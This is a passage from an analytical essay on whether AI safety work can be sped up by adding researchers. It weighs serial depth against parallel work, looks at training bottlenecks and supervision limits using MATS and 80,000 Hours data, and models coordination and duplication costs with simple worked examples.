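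The cliff also depends on knowing how long the longest piece takes. Suppose it could take anything from 1 to 100 years, with every doubling equally likely, as in Cotton-Barratt's treatment of problems of unknown difficulty. It would then be as likely to take 2 to 4 years as 20 to 40. Moving the deadline from 26 years to 24 lowers the chance of finishing that piece from 71% to 69%, while moving it from four years to two lowers the chance from 30% to 15%. Under this uncertainty, two years of serial time matter far more when the deadline is close, and they aren't decisive when it is far away. Hiring doesn't change the odds for that piece in either case.

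### Why theory might be slower than observation

Soares doesn't think all alignment research is serial. He expects research to be easy to divide up when it stays close to the behaviour of existing systems, because many people can observe a system at once. If researchers had good enough tools for looking inside an AI, for example, a very large number of them could study the first human-level system together and build an account of how it thinks.

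Theory is different, in his view, because people can't divide up the work until they have the right concepts. He sees the same pattern in the histories of mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. A field builds on concepts that are slightly wrong, then a new generation learns its methods while still young enough to see the problem in a new way, and replaces the concepts. If alignment needs three rounds of this, they won't fit into five years, however many researchers the field has. Even 25 years seems fast to him. Training new researchers takes years in any case, but his argument requires a slower process, in which people grow up with one framework and then abandon it.

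Soares chose these few famous cases himself, and they concern some of the deepest changes in the history of science. Alignment may not need a change that deep. The cases also don't show how much of the delay was unavoidable. Soares mentions general relativity as work that needed years of one person's concentrated thought. Einstein had his first idea for it in 1907 and published the final equations in 1915. By early 1913 he had already considered equations close to the final ones, but he rejected them. An independent group might have kept them and finished more than two years sooner.

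Those two years were *search time*, which people spend on approaches that turn out to be wrong. Parallel attempts shorten search time, because the first group to succeed ends the search for everyone, but they don't shorten the minimum duration, the time the work would take if everyone chose the right approach immediately. Suppose one team takes eight years on average to find the right idea, with an equal chance of success at every moment, and then three years to test it. One team needs 11 years on average. Eight independent teams need four, because their search takes one year on average, and a thousand teams still need slightly more than three.

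The chance of finishing before a deadline depends on how much time is left over for searching:

| Time left | One team | Eight teams |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 58% | more than 99% |
| 4 years | 12% | 63% |
| 2 years | 0% | 0% |

The seven extra teams add 42 percentage points with ten years left and 51 with four years left. So extra people can be more valuable shortly before a deadline than long before it, but they add nothing once the time left is shorter than the minimum duration.

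The calculation assumes that the teams are independent. Eight teams that share a mistaken concept will search in the same wrong places. Trammell makes this point about copies of an AI model, whose biases are highly correlated, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. If Soares is right that whole generations of researchers share bad concepts, parallel search would help less than the table implies. But a funder could remedy that by funding people who disagree with each other, without waiting 25 years.

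### Does safety research divide worse than AI research?

The claim that safety work is unusually serial is older than Soares's model. His colleague Yudkowsky argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that safe AI would require more mathematics and insight, whereas developers could build an unsafe AI from many separate pieces with help from raw computing power. ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI", AI that is safe and beneficial.) If so, adding people and money to both kinds of research at the same rate favours unsafe AI. He concluded that slower economic growth would probably be good, since it would leave more calendar time for work that is hard to do in parallel.

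Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later ran AI safety at the US government's main AI agency, objected in the comments below Yudkowsky's essay. He said the argument relied on five claims. One was that serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, is the main difficulty of a theory of safe AI compared with work on unsafe AI. He thought none of the five could be defended as more than 50% likely, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that people can make almost any event, including a moon landing, look improbable by splitting it into enough steps.

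Most of that dispute disappears if the arrival date is fixed, because the claims about economic growth, and with them the 1% figure, no longer matter. The disagreement about serial depth remains, and neither side had data on it. Yudkowsky's expectation about computing power has held up well. The podcast interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) discusses an OpenAI estimate that the computing power behind the most demanding AI systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years. That supports Yudkowsky's view of how AI research progresses, but it is weak evidence about whether safety research can progress in the same way.

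Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, questioned a different step in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*. A more productive economy lets each person do more in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several people would otherwise have shared. Driverless cars, for instance, would give a researcher more hours to think. On this view, growth helps serial work more than divisible work. The argument also applies with a fixed date, because shortening each step lets more steps fit in before the deadline, just as adding time would. Better software, quicker access to models and less time on grant applications would help, though none shortens a step that consists mostly of waiting. AI systems that think faster than people could shorten the thinking far more than any of these.

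Christiano returned to the subject of speed in a 2019 interview, in a passage transcribed in Bensinger (2019), *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. He thought that if all AI research, including safety, went 20% faster, the effect on the long-term future would be "roughly a wash". The question assumed that both would speed up by the same proportion, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny would happen, so his answer is not evidence that safety research divides as well as AI research does, though people sometimes take it that way. Elsewhere in the passage, Christiano compares the present field with one that has twice as many AI researchers, half of whom care about the long term. He prefers the larger field, and names less time to think about alignment as its main drawback.

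He has since become more worried about time. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, he now thinks the world should probably slow down until it has the security, governance and risk management to stop AI development when that matters most. That position depends only on some preparations taking longer than the current pace of AI allows, not on safety research being especially hard to divide.

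A more practical objection to Soares is that engineering work can often be split effectively among many people, as wartime crash programmes suggest. The usual reply is that this works only once engineers know what they're trying to build, and that nobody yet knows this for alignment. The reply seems right for a complete solution that works on AI far more capable than people. But much current safety work has a fairly clear target. For example, the linear probes in the previous section detected harmful requests well, and several teams could develop them for different uses at the same time. If methods like these can keep roughly human-level systems under control for long enough, the theory might not have to be ready when such systems first arrive.

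It's also hard to tell in advance which work is serial. Divisible research can show that a long project isn't worth finishing, or reveal a shorter way to the same result. The comparisons between sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which several groups could run at once, did both to some extent. They gave researchers a reason to leave a slow line of work. A funder who supported only the research that looked most serial would miss results like these. So Soares's argument is a better reason to start some slow projects now than to neglect everything else.

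Researchers have barely studied this question. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed period. Fixing the period would separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over time. However, a well-defined problem would probably divide more easily than most alignment work.

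### When slow work should start

If some research has a long minimum duration, someone should start it early. But early work has drawbacks, as Ord argued in 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. People understand distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade on one AI safety problem may find that a different problem was more important, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved their problem anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the work easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

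He thought other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a field's course, improving people's skills or making an organisation more efficient brings benefits for longer if done early. Work that brings in more people or money can grow exponentially for a time, so he suggested that an hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, then moving to specific research. He made exceptions for early research that would show which risks were credible or help attract mainstream academics.

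Serial depth was his reason for doing some of the specific research sooner. Research that needs a long series of discoveries may be like a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. He was less certain about this factor than about any other he considered. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead research should start.

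The longest chain of research steps that must happen in order determines how late people can start. If the deadline is 2038, Ord's current median, and the chain takes two years, people could start it in 2036, when they'd know much more about the systems involved. If it takes 25 years, as in Soares's model, they should have started in 2013. The case for waiting is weaker now than it was in 2014. Ord was then using surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and no one could experiment on anything much like it. Researchers can now study systems that already show some of the failures they worry about, and with less time left, further delay would rule out more projects.

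### Where the calendar time goes

Safety researchers sometimes have to wait for a model worth studying, and that wait is easier to date than the progress of a theory. In the 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christiano described OpenAI's work on two ideas for supervising capable AI. In *debate*, AI systems argue with each other and a person judges who is right. In *amplification*, people answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. Much of the previous year's work had gone into infrastructure and larger language models, so that the team could start to see the behaviour it wanted to study. More theorists wouldn't have produced those models sooner, and although more engineers might have, adding them would also have risked bringing advanced AI closer.

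Another of Christiano's methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, involved the same wait. People compare an AI system's outputs, and the system learns to produce the ones they prefer. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, with tests on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI researchers applied it to language models in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020. In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained this way the default in its service for software developers, and it launched ChatGPT that November.

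The method took about four and a half years to get from the first paper to wide use, but it could have taken less. OpenAI didn't announce GPT-3, a far more capable language model than its predecessors, until 2020, and wide use followed within two years. Later methods could also build on the earlier steps. Anthropic published *constitutional AI*, in which an AI system judges outputs against written principles, in December 2022 and released Claude, a model trained partly with this method, three months later. The paper came near the end of the development work, so the whole process took longer than three months. Both methods succeeded, but many others never reach a product, so a funder shouldn't treat four and a half years as a typical wait for a new idea, or three months as typical for a refinement.

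Training runs also add a wait, because a model learns through a long series of small adjustments, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Trammell notes that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but that shortening each one requires technical advances such as faster chips. Suppose it takes six months to train a model, test it and decide what to change. A team with one year left can do this twice. Ten teams can train twenty models in that year, but they still have only one chance to apply what they learn, between the first ten models and the last ten.

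Independent checks come after training and take time too. 80,000 Hours reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic assessing how AI was accelerating the company's research. At the rate of progress METR found, 1.9 times the earlier rate, benchmark scores would rise as much in those 11 weeks as they used to in 21. As progress speeds up, a check of fixed length therefore covers a smaller share of the progress made by the time it ends, unless the evaluators can work while the company is still training the next model.

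Hardware for enforcing an international agreement may take longer still. If the United States and China agreed to pause the training of new models, each would want proof that the other's data centres were only running existing ones. 80,000 Hours interviewed Tom Milton, whose company Amodo Design builds prototypes of such hardware. Engineers have to design custom devices, test their security and let both sides try to break them, and then manufacturers have to produce them and governments have to trust them. Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers in the world work on the problem, so hiring more could probably speed up several steps and let teams try different designs at once. But testers can't attack a device before someone has designed it, so more hiring can't fit the whole sequence into the few weeks after a deal.

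Some waits in lawmaking are set by fixed dates. The governor of Illinois signed an AI law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits it requires begin in 2028. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, those audits would come too late, however many auditors the state had. Legislators could have chosen an earlier date, though auditors and companies need time to prepare. Elections are less flexible. 80,000 Hours thinks that support for tough AI rules in the new US Congress falls short of the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. Unless that support grows or the president's position changes, such rules would have to wait until a new president takes office in January 2029.

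People can shorten some of these waits by doing part of the work early. 80,000 Hours expects Congress to act after another serious AI incident and to choose from whatever proposals are available then. If experts have already drafted and criticised a bill, Congress won't have to wait for that work. Engineers can also build verification tools in advance. Milton says that if the two governments reached a deal next month, they could only check it by shutting data centres down completely. A deal may never come, but if engineers waited for one, they would have no time to build the tools.

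## How fast can the field train people who can lead research?

The field can recruit new graduates within months, but they need years to become senior researchers who can set a research direction and supervise others. If the field tries to grow quickly, the number of people who need supervision rises well before the number who can provide it.

Supervision also takes time away from research. A supervisor helps a junior researcher choose a question worth answering, notices when an experiment measures the wrong thing, reads drafts and says when to give up on a project. If this takes one day a week per trainee, a senior researcher with three trainees has two days a week left for their own work. They could supervise six trainees in the same three days by giving each half a day, but the trainees would then spend more time on bad projects. The sixth trainee would therefore add less than the first,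 even if both were equally able.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. About 20 mentors supervised 63 people that winter. For 95% of the mentors, time spent on one more trainee would have come out of their own projects. Most were apparently willing to give up that time, but the programme couldn't admit as many people as they wanted in that round because it was short of money, not supervision.

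Research managers can make a mentor's time go further. MATS has said that its mentors often have only one or two hours a week to discuss technical work, so it employs research managers to help trainees with the rest. The median mentor in the winter programme credited them with a 10% increase in the mentor's own output. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, but research managers are still among the hardest people to find.

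### What employers say they need

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs the programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, concluded that a shortage of senior people was a major bottleneck for technical organisations, even those with money to hire. These organisations look for people who need almost no supervision because they can't spare the time to train anyone. They also rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, since a bad hire would take up scarce supervision time. As a result, promising junior candidates struggle to get the jobs in which they would learn to work independently.

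Employers found *research taste* the hardest skill to develop. It is the judgement to pick promising directions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Employers now mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on someone else's research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine work. Some employers complained that three-month training projects are too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

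The interviews also suggest that AI tools have so far helped senior engineers more than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices when AI-written code is badly designed and corrects it, while a junior engineer often accepts it and leaves colleagues with code they have to rewrite. If this is typical, senior engineers can now do more in an hour, so each hour they spend on supervision displaces more of their other work.

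This is useful evidence about what employers think, but it can't show how severe the shortage is. Teichman summarised impressions and didn't count anything, so the study doesn't estimate how many juniors a senior can supervise or how fast quality falls beyond that number. MATS chose the organisations itself and conducted few interviews about governance. Some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't get approval for the posts. MATS also trains researchers and asked for donations at the end of its report, so it has an interest in concluding that the field needs better training. Some findings are unfavourable to MATS, however, including the complaint about three-month projects and the expectation that demand for junior technical staff will fall within two to five years.

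*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also finds a shortage of senior people, but it relies heavily on material from MATS, so it adds little independent evidence. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* adds a bit more, describing a field with many early-career people and few experienced managers, where experienced staff sometimes have to manage even when they'd be more useful doing something else.

### How many people are there to supervise?

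Around 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, according to a projection in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, an essay by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes. A fellowship is a period of supervised research that usually lasts a few months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, which is slightly less selective, made offers to 126 of the 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for its summer 2026 programme, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

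The projection covers about 20 very different programmes, including some that can be done remotely and part-time. It also counts some people who have done a fellowship before. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine of the more advanced programmes. He found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship and 12.4% had done one earlier. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, though he judged this quickly by eye, and people who have left the field may be less likely to list a fellowship.

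It's hard to say how large this intake is relative to the field, because nobody has a good count of the field. 80,000 Hours says a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did in 2025. Kairos and Constellation refer to "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in other roles. Rocket and colleagues estimated that there were about 500 technical researchers in early 2024. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no high-quality estimate more recent than Benjamin Todd's from 2023.

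Some of these numbers can't be counts of the same group of people. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2021, now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only slightly more than a thousand people, that would be nearly all of them, which is hard to believe because many researchers joined before BlueDot existed. Either the field is much larger or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety role. A count could reasonably include or leave out academics who study the reliability of AI without calling it safety, engineers who spend half their time on it, and civil servants who work on AI rules.

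To judge the supervision limit, we most need to know the number of senior researchers, but no one has published an estimate. With 2,000 newcomers, 200 supervisors would have to take ten each, which is clearly too many, while 1,000 supervisors would take two each and the limit would hardly matter.

MATS's own figures give no sign that its shortage of mentoring is getting worse. It had about three trainees for each mentor in winter 2023–24, while a typical cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. (Several mentors may share a fellow, so each fellow doesn't necessarily get proportionally more attention.) In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS writes that applications are growing 2.2-fold a year from would-be mentors and 1.8-fold from would-be fellows. MATS expected to accept only 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme. So plenty of people are willing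 to supervise, but MATS is short of either people it trusts to set a good direction or money to pay for their trainees.

### When a trainee pays off

Training takes up senior researchers' time before it produces any research, so a deadline can arrive before the trainee's output makes up for that time. In the invented example here, one senior-year is the research that a senior researcher does in a year. Supervising a trainee takes 0.2 senior-years in the first year and 0.1 in the second. The trainee produces nothing in the first year, 0.2 senior-years in the second and 0.5 in every year after that.

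After one year, the field has lost 0.2 senior-years. In the second year the trainee produces 0.1 more than their supervision takes, which reduces the loss to 0.1. In the third year they produce 0.5 and need no more supervision, so they make up the remaining loss in a fifth of a year, 2.2 years after training began. If the deadline is closer than that, the field would finish more research by not training this person.

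| Time until the deadline | Net gain if the trainee produces nothing in year one | Net gain if the trainee produces 0.2 in year one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 years | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 years | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 10 years | +3.9 | +4.1 |

The right-hand column may be closer to the truth for the most selective programmes. MATS followed 36 people who continued their projects after its main programme in 2024, and 75% of them published a paper, a forum post or a codebase. Fellows in a programme run by Anthropic studied *subliminal learning*, in which one AI model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. But these trainees were supervised, and often worked on their mentors' ideas. We can't give them full credit for the results, because the mentors might have produced some of them anyway.

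The estimate of supervision time could also be too high. Two hours of a 40-hour week is 0.05 senior-years per year. If supervision takes that much time in both years, even a trainee who produces nothing in the first year will have made up for it after 16 months. But those two hours include only the conversations, and they are enough only because MATS selects its fellows so carefully and pays research managers to help them.

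Other changes push the break-even point later. If it takes six months for anyone to use a result, research has to be finished six months before the deadline, and training breaks even only if the deadline is at least 2.7 years away. If half of the trainees leave the field after two years, the average trainee breaks even only slightly later, after 2.4 years, but the gain over ten years falls by half.

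### How fast supervisors multiply

Some trainees become supervisors, so growth can compound. Suppose the field has 100 senior researchers. Over four years, each trains three people, and half of the trainees become senior researchers. The field then has 250 senior researchers, and if the pattern continues, it has 625 after another four years. At that rate, the field grows by about 26% a year on average.

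The average growth rate of 26% a year doesn't show the delay, though. If growth were steady, the field would have 199 senior researchers after three years, but in this example it still has 100 because nobody has finished training. A larger intake wouldn't help by then either. It might not help even after four years if each senior researcher took six trainees and gave each less attention. If only a quarter of those trainees became senior researchers, the field would still have 250.

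People are at every stage of training, so some become senior each year. Most of those who will become senior in the next three years have already started. A funder with a three-year deadline can still affect how many of them succeed, for instance by paying second-year researchers who would otherwise leave, or by letting them supervise a newcomer with help. Funding beginners would increase the number of supervisors only after the deadline.

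Kidd would like the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, which requires growth of between 33% and 78% a year. He reports that the number of researchers whom MATS has trained and placed is growing by 25% a year, which would give a sixfold increase over the same period. MATS (2026) announced an expansion to three fellowships a year, each lasting about ten weeks. That raises the number of people who start, but it doesn't make them senior any sooner. If better training cut the four years in the example to three, growth would rise from 26% to 36% a year, and the first new supervisors would arrive a year earlier.

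Kidd's solution is more founders, since a new organisation can create jobs that existing ones can't. But a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* points out that founders constantly have to judge what is best, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear feedback when they are wrong, and so doesn't want to loudly encourage junior people to found organisations. If that's right, founders mostly come from the same small group as supervisors, and someone who leaves a research team to start an organisation may reduce supervision for a few years before increasing it.

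### Are later entrants less able, or less well supervised?

People who worry about rapid growth often say that it *dilutes* the field, meaning that the average quality of researchers falls. This could happen because programmes have already taken the most able applicants, in which case stricter selection would help. It could also happen because each newcomer gets less supervision, a problem that more supervisors would solve but stricter selection wouldn't.

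Kidd doesn't find the worry about ability convincing. He argues that most smart people don't work on AI safety, so programmes can grow without accepting weaker candidates. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that hosts much of the field's online discussion, disagreed strongly. He thought it obvious that the median MATS participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half of the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd rejected that claim and said that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved.

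The acceptance rate is weak evidence of participants' quality, because it also falls when many weak candidates apply. Coding scores are better evidence, but Habryka cares much less about coding than about whether people understand the risk and can think about strategy. He suspected that mentors' ratings had improved because MATS now has more mentors who want good engineers. Kidd largely agreed with that explanation but considered the change an improvement. Both could be right if participants have become better engineers and worse strategists. That would be a net loss for the supply of future supervisors, given how much employers in the MATS interviews valued research taste.

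Kidd thinks the share of participants inclined to create new research directions has fallen, though the number of such participants has generally risen. Suppose 20% of a cohort of 30 people have this inclination, and 10% of a cohort of 120. The larger cohort has 12 such people instead of 6. Returns diminish, because it takes four times as many places to get twice as many of these people. But the larger cohort is still a gain unless the extra participants take supervision away from the six who would have been there anyway.

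In summer 2026, 804 applicants reached the final stage of selection for MATS, and mentors put 189 of them on their ranked lists. Of those, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list, so the programme could have grown by half without taking anyone its mentors hadn't ranked. Growing further would have meant taking applicants whom every mentor had passed over, although some mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names. Kairos and Constellation believe that returns from additional researchers are already falling, especially outside the most talented 10%. They have worked with many newcomers, but they made this argument while announcing a programme for people who want to do something other than research.

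Habryka also argues that as more people want to join, more of those turned away will feel that they deserved a place, and some will try to game the selection process or weaken its standards. Kidd hasn't noticed much pressure of this kind at MATS, but accepts that it might arise later or affect the field as a whole.

To find out whether too little supervision or lower ability causes any decline, a programme could admit people with similar test scores, randomly give some of them more supervision, and see who is doing good independent work two years later. Kidd has suggested a weaker test, comparing different training programmes over the long term. One of them, SPAR, recently accepted about 300 people, three times as many as MATS. He would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less impact than the average MATS participant, but the programmes differ in both whom they select and how they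 teach, so comparing them wouldn't separate the two causes.

### Can the field get around the limit?

The most obvious way to avoid a long training period is to hire experienced people. A researcher who has led a university group for ten years knows how to supervise. Suppose such a person needs 0.1 senior-years of help in the first year, and produces 0.3 in that year and 0.8 in each later year. The net gain after one year would be 0.2, compared with a net loss of 0.2 for the beginner in the table. Experienced hires are also the only new people who could become supervisors before a three-year deadline. In the growth example, hiring 50 people who could supervise from the start would raise the number of senior researchers from 100 to 150 immediately, and to 375 after four years.

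How well recruiting experienced people from other fields works probably depends on the job. In policy, outside experience may be what the field lacks, since much of what people need to know about government can't be learned from reading. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a list from the think tank IAPS, includes a senior fellow who has spent more than two decades in national security and technology policy and was a senior US Army official. In technical research, a newcomer from industry may run a team well but need time to learn which safety questions are worth asking. Persuading people to move can also be hard when AI companies can offer some of them millions of dollars. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies several groups that advise experienced people on how to switch, but no method that brings them in on a large scale.

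Filling places that already exist might take even fewer resources. The same review reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, based on the author's own unpublished research. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants*, however, says that far more people apply than programmes can take. Both can be true if programmes leave a place empty when they can't find anyone who meets their standard. With thousands of applications, reviewers have little time for each one, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so some of the people they reject would have done better than some they accept. A programme with empty places could therefore admit a few more applicants near the threshold, but their mentors would have less time for their own research.

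Other people enter the field without waiting for a place on a training programme. In the winter 2023–24 programme, 24% of participants said they might otherwise have done alignment research on their own without a mentor. Someone who does this takes up none of a supervisor's time at first. Kidd has argued that it's usually a worse option for them, because training a researcher often requires an apprenticeship to pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. He has a stake in this argument because he runs an apprenticeship programme, but he also reports that participants with earlier experience of safety research generally thought the programme had been much better than their alternatives or essential for finding collaborators. Self-directed work also postpones some of the senior researchers' effort, because they have to check it later. It seems most promising where anyone can tell whether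 the work succeeded, as in finding a way around a model's safeguards, and least promising for choosing a new research direction.

Finally, a funder may reply that nobody knows the deadline, and that training yields a lot if AI comes later than expected. The table supports this. Training the unproductive beginner loses 0.2 senior-years if AI arrives in one year, but gains 3.9 if it arrives in ten. If these are the only two possibilities, training is worthwhile as long as the chance of ten years is above about 5%.

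But this treats a senior-year as equally valuable in both cases, and it may be worth more if AI arrives while the field is still small. If it is worth ten times as much when AI arrives in a year, the chance that AI takes ten years to arrive would have to exceed 34%.

The funder could also wait a year and start the training then if AI hasn't arrived. With equal values again, waiting avoids the loss of 0.2 in the first case. In the second, it loses only 0.5, the value of the trainee's final year of work. Training now is therefore better only if the chance of ten years exceeds 29%. But waiting is an option only if a supervisor will be free next year. If every supervisor will already be full, the field can't make up for a trainee it didn't take this year, and the 5% figure applies. So when supervisors are scarce every year, there's less reason to delay training, unless the funder is nearly certain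 that little time is left.

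## What is lost when more people work at the same time?

Suppose 200 newcomers to a field have supervisors and now need something to work on. If they join existing projects, everyone on those projects has to spend more time keeping the others informed, which is a loss to *coordination*. If they start their own projects, some will do work that another group is already doing, which is a loss to *duplication*. Reducing one loss tends to increase the other, because groups that discuss their plans in advance are less likely to repeat each other's experiments but have less time to run their own.

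### Coordination within one project

The best-known claim about coordination comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he admitted he was oversimplifying. He argued that newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, someone has to divide the work again, and a larger group has more people who need to talk to each other.

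For example, six engineers with 18 person-months of work left would finish in three months. Their manager adds three more, who need two months to become useful and each take up half of a colleague's time until then. In those two months the team does 9 person-months of work instead of 12. All nine engineers then do the remaining 9 in the third month, so they finish on the same date as the original six would have. Any time lost to extra meetings would make them finish later than that. If the project had 36 person-months left instead, the larger team would finish in five months and the original six in six, so adding people can help if it happens early enough. But if there's a fixed deadline two months away, the team gets a quarter less done by then if it adds the new engineers.

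Team members still have to spend time talking to each other after the training ends, and the total time grows faster than the team. Ten people form 45 pairs and 50 people form 1,225, so a team five times as large has about 27 times as many pairs. If every pair needs 15 minutes a week, each person spends about two hours a week on these conversations in a group of ten, about 12 hours in a group of 50, and a full 40-hour week in a group of 161.

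Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If the 50 people form five teams of ten, and only the five team leads talk across teams, the number of pairs falls from 1,225 to 235. But information then reaches other teams only if a lead notices that it matters.

Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, proposed a formula for how much work a system does as it gets more processors, and people have since applied it to teams. The work that $N$ people do, measured in what one person could do alone, is

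$$\frac{N}{1 + \sigma(N-1) + \kappa N(N-1)}$$

Here $\sigma$ represents waiting for something that people can't use at the same time, such as the attention of the one person who approves experiments, and $\kappa$ represents the effort of keeping pairs of people up to date. If $\kappa$ is zero, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law and output rises towards a ceiling as people are added, but if $\kappa$ is above zero, output eventually falls.

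With the invented values $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, ten people do the work of 6.5. Output peaks at about 31 people, who do the work of 9. Adding another 69 people reduces it to the work of 6.3, which is less than ten people do. The same 100 people would do the work of 65 if they formed ten teams of ten that didn't need to coordinate with each other.

Gunther's formula therefore applies to work whose parts must all fit together, such as writing one piece of software or testing one model before its release, and not to a whole research field. A new group that studies a different question in a different city takes almost no time from existing groups, so a field can keep growing long after its individual projects have become too large.

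There is little direct evidence on this from safety organisations. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argues that alignment organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its ability to manage research dilutes its vision. He says that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. But his other example suggests that the problem is too few leaders, not too many people. After a long hiring freeze, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hired five people as soon as a suitable lead joined. These are brief remarks in a memo written to start a discussion, and Kidd doesn't measure how any organisation's output changed as it grew. They support the previous section's account of scarce supervisors at least as well as they support Brooks.

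### Duplication between projects

Separate projects avoid most coordination costs, but their results may overlap. Trammell contrasts research with ordinary production, where twice as many factories can always make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same work. If two research teams write the same paper, they produce little more than one team would, because everyone can already use the first copy.

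How often teams duplicate each other's work depends on how many good projects there are and how much the teams know about each other. Suppose there are 20 equally good projects, and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. On average, 10 teams cover about 8 different projects, 20 teams cover 13, and 40 teams cover 17. The first doubling increases useful work by 60%, and the second by only 36%.

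With more time, the field could use the same amount of labour and repeat less work. If ten of the 20 teams went first and published their results, the other ten could choose from the remaining projects, and all 20 teams would cover about 15 projects instead of 13.

A deadline makes this worse if it rules out some of the projects. If only ten of the 20 can finish in time, ten teams cover 6.5 of them on average and 20 teams cover 8.8. Doubling the number of teams then covers 35% more projects instead of 60% more, because the teams have fewer projects to spread across.

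Real teams don't pick projects at random. They avoid some duplication by hearing about each other's plans at conferences and through funders, but they also crowd into whatever seems promising at the time, as many did with sparse autoencoders. A public list of current projects would be an easy way to reduce duplication, provided that teams kept it up to date and companies were willing to reveal what their safety researchers were doing.

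### How large is the loss?

Economists summarise the loss with the crowding exponent $\lambda$. For a given stock of knowledge, doubling the number of researchers multiplies a field's yearly output by $2^\lambda$, which is 1.41 when $\lambda = 0.5$. In the example with random choices, the first doubling corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.7 and the next to 0.4, so $\lambda$ may fall as a field grows.

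Published estimates differ so much that some imply crowding and others don't. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined estimates from many earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the resources that go into research raises yearly output by only 15%. They also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that published results aren't representative of all the results researchers get. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour and in those that used statistical methods meant to isolate cause and effect. Both patterns suggest that 0.2 is too low for the effect of adding people.

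For the US economy, *Estimating Idea Production* gets a best fit of $\lambda$ = 1.33, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles output. But the standard error is above 0.8, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one. The estimate is imprecise because productivity and the number of researchers both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on $\lambda$ as three independent ones would. When the survey repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, six produced a negative $\lambda$, which would mean that adding researchers slowed progress.

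AI research is closer to AI safety, and the estimates for it show the opposite. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields and get a $\lambda$ of 1.40. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which presents a theoretical model of AI research done partly by AI systems, assumes that $\lambda$ is at most 1 because parallel efforts duplicate each other.

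A value above 1 is possible, because researchers share tools and data, and a larger field can support specialists. But other factors probably explain at least part of the 1.40 figure. Ho and Whitfill counted only people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring area whose work contributed. The computing power available to researchers also grew very quickly in the same period. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of the returns to research may therefore include gains that came from computing power rather than from researchers.

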